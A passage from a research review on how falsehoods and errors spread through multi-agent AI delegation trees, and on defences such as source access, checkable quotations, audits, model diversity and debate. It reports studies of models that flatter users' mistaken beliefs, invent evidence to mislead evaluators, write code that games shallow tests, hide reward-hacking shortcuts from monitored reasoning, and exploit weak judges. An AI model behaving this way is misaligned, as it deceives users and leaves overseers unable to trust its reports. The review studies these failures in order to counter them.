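An agent can also become more likely to adopt an error when several others repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows a false claim planted in the standing instructions of a team's first agent. In teams arranged in a line, the claim advanced one agent at a time. When an agent receives messages from several others, the paper's model treats each sender as a separate chance of adopting the error. If each sender has a 30% chance of passing it on, the agent's chance of adopting it rises from 30% with one sender to 66%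 with three. Three independent reports should be more convincing than one, but the model gives the same 66% if all three senders got the claim from one source. Agents are supposed to follow their instructions, so a claim planted there may spread more easily than an ordinary mistake.

### Does a coordinator contain errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of team structures. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. The models worked alone or in one of four kinds of team, and each arrangement had a similar total budget of steps. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers end to end without comparing them. In "centralized" teams, a coordinating model assigned the work and reviewed the results over several rounds. In the other two kinds, agents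 could talk to one another directly.

The table shows how often single agents and these two kinds of team failed on four of the benchmarks, calculated from the average scores.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 37% |
| Web research | 68% | 79% | 68% |
| Office tasks | 37% | 44% | 38% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 72% |

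Teams did well at financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, but badly at crafting, which has to happen step by step. In crafting, one team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

Centralized teams failed less often than independent ones on all four benchmarks, which suggests that having a coordinator read and compare the reports helps. But the coordinator also directed the work, and centralized teams exchanged far more messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading and comparing reports. On a fifth benchmark, which involves running commands on a computer, the centralized team did worse than both the single agent and the independent team. That comparison used only 20 tasks per configuration.

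Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, as estimated from the agents' logs, although the paper's introduction describes them as evidence that mistakes multiply on their way to the final answer. By the researchers' own measure of failed tasks, failures rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. They could not have risen 17-fold on the benchmarks in the table, because single agents already failed on more than a third of the tasks.

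### Few nodes choose between rivals

Most of these systems never require a node to choose just one of several competing messages to forward, as Wentworth's helper must.

| System | Layers or handoffs | Reports each node receives | What the node does with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summarizer of Wu and colleagues | Usually four layers | 10–13, then up to 8 higher up | Merges them |
| Summary tree of Sarthi and colleagues | Three layers in one example | 6.7 on average | Merges them |
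| Relay of Zeng | Six handoffs | One | Restates it |
| Note-passing line of Liu | Eight agents | One, plus its own attempt | Writes a new note |
| Puzzle solver of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues | Varies with the puzzle | Varies, up to a set limit | Merges them and may correct them |
| Centralized teams of Kim and colleagues | Two layers | Three in one example | Reviews and combines them |

The coordinator in a centralized team comes closest, since it can see that two agents disagree and decide which to believe. But Kim and colleagues scored only whether the team completed the task, so we can't tell from the scores whether a coordinator that chose wrongly had picked the more persuasive report. The systems are therefore better evidence about noise, omission and drift than about selection. They are also shallow or unbranched, so none of them tests Wentworth's argument with the enormous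 number of competing messages it depends on.

Merging still involves some selection, and leaving something out can make a report more convincing. In the migraine tree, a helper that couldn't open one of the three trials might write, "The trials show a modest benefit." This reads better than "I could read only two of the three trials," and it gives the official no reason to ask about the third.

Instructions hardly helped in Liu's experiment, but they might help here. The official can ask every helper to mention any trial it couldn't open, and each helper has the information it needs to do so. But no instruction will get a helper to report a pattern that appears only when someone reads all three trials together.

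## Does selection for approval favour falsehood?

Developers train most AI models on choices between answers, as OpenAI did with its book summarizer. The model writes several answers to a question, and people or other models choose between them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developer then adjusts the first model so that it more often writes answers that the reward model scores highly. When people make the choices, developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

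Selection for approval happens before anyone builds a delegation tree. If approval favours convincing falsehoods even slightly, every node starts out tending to write them. Copies of one model share this tendency, so a majority vote among three of them won't remove it. Whether approval favours falsehood depends on whether the more persuasive of the competing answers also tend to be the more accurate ones. Several experiments have measured both persuasiveness and accuracy.

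### How training multiplies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one kind of convincing falsehood, an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose the migraine drug doesn't work, and someone asks a model, "How strong is the evidence that this drug works?" Some of the model's possible answers accept the premise and others correct it. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high rewards. It follows that

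odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average e^(βr) of agreeing answers) / (average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

The ratio on the right plays the same role as w, the preference for forwarding false messages. Training makes the model agree with false beliefs more often if the ratio is above 1 and less often if it is below 1. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one by the same amount, doubling β squares the ratio, which has the same effect as adding a second handoff.

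The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A ratio of 2 raises agreement from 50% to 67%, but only from 1% to 2%. Training therefore does little damage on facts that the model already gets right almost every time.

In tests on a range of models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that this gap predicted which way the trained model drifted. They also show that, under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest, so agreement may increase even if correcting answers score better on average. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses that the drift depends on biases in people's choices, and that RLHF doesn't always increase agreement.

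In a delegation tree, a model's "user" is usually the node above it, so a model that has learned to agree with its user will tend to confirm any hunch in its task description.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write N answers and the reward model pick the one it scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove that this "best-of-N" method follows a similar rule, amplifying whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. The method closely resembles what a node does when it asks N helpers the same question and forwards the most convincing reply.

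### Chatbots selected for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used best-of-N on a large scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. A model with web search then checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and its accuracy ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

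In some conditions, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one predicted to be most persuasive. The table compares this selection method with other changes, in percentage points. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
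| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No clear change | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a Llama model to make up information | No clear change | −2.5 |

The first row is the closest to selection in a tree. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. If the Llama models' accuracy started near that level, picking the most persuasive reply raised the odds that a claim was inaccurate by about 15%. That would put w at about 1.15, close to the 1.2 in the earlier calculations. Picking replies this way had less effect on how persuasive commercial models were, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

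Accuracy probably fell because persuasive chatbots made more factual claims and got a larger share of them wrong, rather than because false claims were more convincing than true ones. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that, for a given number of claims, having more inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up didn't help either. In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Participants in those conditions therefore heard about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

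Wentworth's argument requires only that a message's fitness depend partly on something other than truth, such as the number of claims it makes. A helper choosing between "On average, no difference from placebo" and a paragraph with eight statistics might well forward the paragraph. But a tree can limit the length of reports, which would leave less room for this kind of persuasion.

Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A designer who replaces a small model with a large one may therefore get more persuasive and more accurate replies, even if picking the most persuasive of the large model's replies reduces accuracy somewhat. The participants were discussing political opinions, which have no correct answer, so they had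 less reason to check each claim than a node that must establish whether a drug works.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training on an audience's choices led language models to write falsehoods. Two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 invented characters, who commented on the messages and chose one. The model then trained on the message that most of the audience preferred.

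The table shows results for a version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored against the untrained model. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the factor by which training multiplied the odds of a false message.

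| Task and model | Gain (points) | False before | False after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | 1.3 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 1.3 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 3.0 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | 0.7 |

Falsehood increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't have known that a trained model had invented the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case. In the sixth case, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require falsehood, even when the audience can't check the claims.

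The absolute rates are much less alarming than the paper's headline figures. The 188.6% increase in disinformation was a rise from under 2% of Qwen's posts to about 5%. The abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the first result came from Llama and the second from Qwen.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from selection. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while gaining almost no customers, which suggests that training on the model's own writing caused some of the inaccuracy by itself. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56% of the time. This confirms that the pitches were more persuasive, but not that the false details made them so.

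### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged its answers with the story in front of them. They were trying to judge correctly and earned more when they did, but they had only three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens.

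Training barely changed how often the model was right. With a reward model that imitated earlier judgments of such arguments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. If about half the model's answers were right, evaluators approved right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and wrong answers about 17 points more often afterward. In the earlier formula, w rose from below 1 to above 1.

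The trained model had learned to argue consistently for one answer and to invent more convincing evidence. One evaluator, shown made-up figures, wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were actually correct. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found that the reward model scored each argument without the story, using only the question and the two possible answers. The model under training was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could increase its reward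 only by making its arguments sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and made some smaller changes. Training on approval then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

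This is good evidence that approval training can favour the truth, but it doesn't fully overturn the original result. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, used a different reward model from the one behind the 58.5% error rate, and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

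The reward model in this experiment judged arguments about stories it hadn't seen. That makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, since anyone training a chatbot would want to fix this flaw. But it may be a better guide to delegation trees, where nearly every reader above the bottom layer also judges arguments about a text it hasn't seen.

In Wen and colleagues' other task, ten computing students judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. A pilot had shown that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The students accepted 29.6% of the untrained model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the student's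 own tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

A check can therefore lose much of its value once models have trained against it. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, which made the students rely more on tests. Chandna and colleagues, who didn't rerun this task, point out that the training setup cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may itself have encouraged dense code.

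### Punishing the admission

Approval can also shape what a report leaves out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended), but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.

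The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in its solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned.

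The training in this example penalised an honest remark, and the model made fewer such remarks without behaving any better. This didn't require anyone to find a falsehood persuasive. The same could happen with the helper that couldn't open one of the three migraine trials. If reviewers give lower marks to reports that admit a gap, the model can raise its score by leaving out the admission, which is much easier than finding the missing trial. An instruction to report such gaps would then have to counteract what the model learned in training.

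### When the judge can check

Approval is most likely to favour accuracy when the judge has the source and enough time to use it. An accurate answer is then easier to defend, because its quotations match the text and its figures add up. Workers' choices also improved OpenAI's book summaries. Formal checks can do even better. Shapira and colleagues note that a proof checker or a set of program tests rewards wrong answers only if its designer specified it badly, whereas a reward model may do so because it has learned what people like.

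When the judge sees only the message, or when the model can predict a shallow check, the relation between approval and truth is weaker and can become negative. Better judges should help, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their experiments provide little evidence about expertise. In the chains of medical summaries, knowing the subject helped only the workers who had the original abstract, which gives some reason to doubt that expertise is enough. Debate between opposing models is another way to help a judge who can't check everything alone.

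In the migraine tree, a reviewer can check the bottom helpers' reports against the trials, so training on that reviewer's approval should make the reports more accurate. The helper above works from three summaries. If the summaries overstate the trials and this helper's reviewer reads only the summaries, an answer that overstates all three trials can earn as much approval as a correct one. Training on approval may therefore improve accuracy at the bottom of a tree but improve it less, or even reduce it, further up.

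None of these experiments measured w layer by layer. Each used one kind of judge at one distance from the evidence, and most compared whole models or methods rather than individual messages competing for a reader's attention. Their estimates of w therefore can't simply be multiplied over ten layers. Measuring how w changes with depth would require recording which reports the readers at each layer received, which they forwarded and which were true.

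## Defences that tie answers to evidence

A reviewer near the bottom of the migraine tree can keep reports accurate by checking them against the trials. Designers can also give readers further up something to check, for example by letting every node open the source or by accepting only answers confirmed by an experiment or a formal proof. No single check has to be perfect, but if a falsehood beats every rival, readers with three helpers each have to catch more than two thirds of such falsehoods to stop them from multiplying.

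### Keeping the source within reach

OpenAI's book summarization team liked the idea of letting readers consult the original, but didn't try it. Ou and Lapata (2025) tested a similar idea in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. Their system merges summaries in layers, but also sends up passages from the original document. They ran it with Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 books, each more than 100,000 tokens long. They then checked by hand every claim in several summaries of one novel.

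| What the merging model received | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and passages | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Passages only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The percentages in the first two rows are consistent with summaries containing only 22 claims in total. If so, adding the passages improved the result by just three claims. The automatic scores are better evidence because they cover all the documents. Adding passages raised the larger model's score for agreement with experts' summaries from 42.2 to 45.6 out of 100 on the books, and from 48.2 to 49.7 on the court documents. Scores that compare the summaries with the source text showed no clear gain.

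Passages alone did badly because they dwell on casual dialogue or describe one event at length. A merging node seems to need the summaries for breadth and the passages for accuracy, which means more text to read at every merge. The protection is also incomplete, because each layer can only pick from the passages that the layer below picked. If the helper who read a migraine trial doesn't send up the passage about the placebo group, nobody above will see it.

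Recursive language models close that gap. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design that keeps the full text in a programming environment. The top model sees only the text's length and a short opening. It writes code that searches the text, cuts out pieces and calls other models to read them. Those models can do the same with their pieces, down to a set depth.

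Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as its helper on questions whose answers were spread over 1,000 documents. The recursive system got 91.3% right, at an average cost of $0.99 per question. An agent that summarized the documents as it went got 70.5% right and cost $0.57, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because a much weaker model wrote its summaries. A coding agent that could search the documents in a file got 94.0% right, so being able to search the source probably mattered more than recursion on this task.

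Recursion helped more on a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 43.9 without helpers, 58.0 with one layer of helpers, 65.5 with two and 76.0 with three. But on questions about computer code, a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 66.0 without helpers to 44.0 with three layers. It often made programming mistakes, and each extra layer gave it more chances to make them. So a deeper tree can be more accurate than a shallow one if its nodes are competent and can reopen the source. However, these tasks have definite answers, and none includes a persuasive false report competing with a true one.

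A node that can open the source may open it too late or search it for the wrong thing. In Jagiello and Hills's chains, people who received the original articles along with a peer's message corrected the details but kept much of the slant. A node might do better to read the source before the summary. Even then, a node that searches the trial for "recovered" will find the three patients but may miss the table showing how the placebo group did.

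### Quotations that a program can check

A rule that takes less work to enforce is that every claim must include a link or an exact quotation. A program can then confirm that the page exists and contains the quoted words. This blocks invented sources, though some systems already avoid them. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), several AI research agents looked for older papers on how calcium binds to molecules, and five invented no citations. But when the agents had to extract the measurements, the best got only about 40% right.

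Links have the same weakness, because a working link to a relevant page may not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked the citations in their reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Support also fell as the models searched more. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

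These figures may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The rate depends on who measures it and how, but a working link is poor evidence that a claim is true.

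Exact quotations narrow the search, because a reader can compare one sentence with another. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested them on medical claims. A program first confirmed the quotations word for word, and another model then judged whether they supported the claims. Depending on the model that wrote them, 36% to 79% did so under a strict standard, and 87% to nearly 100% under a lenient one. Most quotations were therefore relevant, but many proved less than the claim asserted. Short claims were supported more often. For GPT-5.4 mini, the strict rate was 77% for claims under 25 words and 52% for claims of 35 words or more, so a designer might require one short claim per quotation.

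Checking that quotations are exact does little to prevent selective quotation. "Three patients stopped having migraines altogether" could be an exact quotation from the trial report. Joined quotations are riskier. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a set of questions about Canadian law, found that a model often joined separate pieces of a statute and left out the text between them. Its checking program accepts such a quotation if every piece appears in the statute, because lawyers legitimately quote this way. Suppose a trial report states that "the drug reduced migraines in one small subgroup but not in patients overall." A helper could join two exact pieces of that sentence to get "the drug reduced migraines in patients overall," and the program would accept it.

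Human fact-checkers have a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression they give. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that AI judges use this verdict less often than they should. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found more generally that models often draw unsupported conclusions from true fragments, and that neither a majority vote nor a reviewing model reliably corrects these errors.

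Researchers also cite selectively. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examines 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies mostly cited work by others who believed in the operation. An article that questioned whether it worked received only two citations. Even if each citation was accurate, the literature as a whole gave the operation more authority than the evidence justified. A tree can guard against this by requiring each helper to quote the strongest evidence for and against its answer, though a reviewer still has to check that the helper looked for opposing evidence.

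### Sending the evidence up with the claim

A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, keep contradictions visible and make their claims easy to check. *Micropublications* proposes a data format for biomedical papers that links each claim to the claims and data that support it. In the migraine tree, the line "The drug may help some patients" would come with the trial, the table, the number of patients and a note of anything the helper couldn't open. The official would still read one line, but could trace it back to the evidence when a decision depended on it.

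Anthropic built part of this into its research tool. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes subagents that store their full results outside the conversation and send the coordinating agent a reference to them, so the results reach the end of the process without any agent retelling them. That probably matters a lot, since agents in Liu's games did much better with notes based on the full record than with notes based on the previous note.

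The research tool also has a separate citation agent. According to theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, this agent reads the finished report and the source documents and attaches a source to each claim, so the lead agent doesn't have to reconstruct the citations from memory. theaiengineer thinks this lets the system separate confident claims from correct ones, which seems too strong. The agent may settle for a page that only roughly supports a sentence, and even a perfect match shows only that the source agrees with the claim, not that the claim is true.

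In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured where the links between claims and sources break. In three open-source research systems, the cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation. Agents that condensed a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the outputs sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the two kinds of agent that condensed several documents made mistakes in 62.0% and 70.8% of their sentences. These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented facts.

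The researchers attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the agent at the top. But their method starts at the top and stops at the first mistake it finds, so a missing citation in the final report can hide a fact invented by an agent lower in the tree.

They also tried two repairs on AI-Q:

- They gave the top agent snippets from the sources instead of other agents' notes. The share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%.
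- They told the top agent not to use information without a citation. The share rose to 69.6%.

Neither change noticeably affected report quality. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement may partly be luck. Still, both repairs add little overhead, and the snippets fit the finding that agents make fewer mistakes with one document than with several.

Provenance can include how sure the helper is of each claim. Words such as "may" tend to disappear when models retell a text, but a probability in a fixed field is harder to drop by accident. Probabilities also let readers combine doubts. If a conclusion needs three independent claims that are each 90% likely, it is only about 73% likely, and an official who saw the claims without probabilities couldn't calculate this. The numbers are useful only if the helpers are well calibrated, meaning that claims they call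 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time. A complete provenance record also doesn't make a bad source reliable.

### Random audits

Following every record to its source would take the official as long as reading the trials, but an auditor can instead trace a random sample of finished claims.

Suppose that 5% of the claims in a system's reports are faulty. The chance that n randomly chosen claims are all sound is 0.95^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the auditor needs this to be no more than 5%:

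0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

If 5% of claims are faulty, an auditor has to trace 59 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If 1% are faulty, the number rises to 299. An auditor who recognizes only half the faults has to trace 119 claims at the 5% rate, because they can detect faults in only 2.5% of claims. If a careful auditor traces 59 claims and finds no faults, the official can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 5%.

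In Hirsch and colleagues' study, people took about ten minutes to check one sentence against the material one agent had received. At that speed, checking 59 claims would take about ten hours, and tracing them through several layers would take longer. Automatic tracing takes much less work, but its verdicts matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two popular claims about irrigation through the scientific literature, one of them across 2,926 documents. It looks for citation trails that end in a document that makes the claim without a source or doesn't make it at all. Experts can evidently cite a statistic for decades, each relying on the one before, without any original evidence for it.

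Audits are better at measuring a system than at protecting any one decision. If a report contains twenty claims and one is false, checking a single claim at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The auditor can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from the claims that the decision depends on, where a persuasive falsehood would do the most harm. But an audit that starts from the finished report can't find what the report left out. To find omissions, the auditor has to start at the bottom of the delegation tree, pick a trial at random and check whether its main finding reached the official.

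### Different models and different sources

Copies of one model share blind spots, and using models from different companies helps less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 tries at each multiple-choice question, some of those answers were probably lucky.

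*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the overlap in forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

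Choosing carefully which models to combine brings modest gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested groups of models selected for their differences. On seven benchmarks, their majority votes gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for comparable groups that answered the same number of questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

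Who developed a model is a poor guide to how much its errors differ from another model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from two model families and found that the two judges with the most similar errors came from different families. A second judge helped most when its errors differed most from the first judge's, whichever family it belonged to. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. The best forecasting groups combined accurate models with different errors, and Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'. A designer should therefore measure how correlated the models' errors are on questions with known answers, and measure again whenever a model changes.

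Using different sources may matter more than using different models. Three unrelated models that read the same flawed trial will probably all report its result, while three copies of one model that read separate trials at least start from separate evidence, provided the trials don't share data. Either arrangement multiplies the compute required, and neither helps if all the branches are biased towards the same kind of falsehood.

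### An opponent for every message

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker model or a person decides who is right. The opponents can narrow a large dispute to a small one. If a helper claims that the drug works, its opponent might reply that the placebo patients did just as well. The helper might then dispute the placebo figures, and the judge would have to check only one table instead of reading forty pages. A helper also has less to gain from a vivid claim that an opponent can refute.

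The best-known test of debate is a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong models in this experiment debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. It reports that the debates helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse when they selected chatbot replies for persuasion with nobody arguing back. Because the judge couldn't see the text, Khan's experiment is a good match for the upper layers of a delegation tree, where helpers know more about the source than their readers do. Another experiment found that when debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without one.

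Debate has a theoretical weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know that one is false. For example, a helper might defend the migraine drug with a 200-step statistical analysis. The opponent can see that the conclusion contradicts the raw figures but can't find the bad step, so it looks to the judge as if the opponent has no case.

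*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate that doesn't require finding the hidden flaw in a false argument. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover can't identify a wrong probability, the estimator wins. The estimator can express doubt by lowering the probabilities, even if it can't find the flaw. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

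In exchange, the method rejects some correct arguments. It accepts an argument only if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims wouldn't change the conclusion much. An argument with 100 essential, independent steps fails this test, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. An argument from several trials that each support the drug is more likely to pass. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. The theorem is about idealized players, so how well real models can play these roles is still unknown.

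Recent experiments on debate give mixed results. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology in front of non-expert human judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, and the judges who saw debates started below that. Some of their gain could have come from just becoming less attached to a wrong first impression.

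Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were similar, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. On diverse panels, the pattern reversed. This is some of the most direct evidence that a group of similar readers can favour false answers, and it supports the suggestion that a delegation tree should not consist of copies of one model.

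Debate can also replace simple approval in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and approval kept rising while accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

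In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, but a short critique can't always explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers take such measures. Stronger models may also find new ways to exploit it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

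### Experiments and proof checkers

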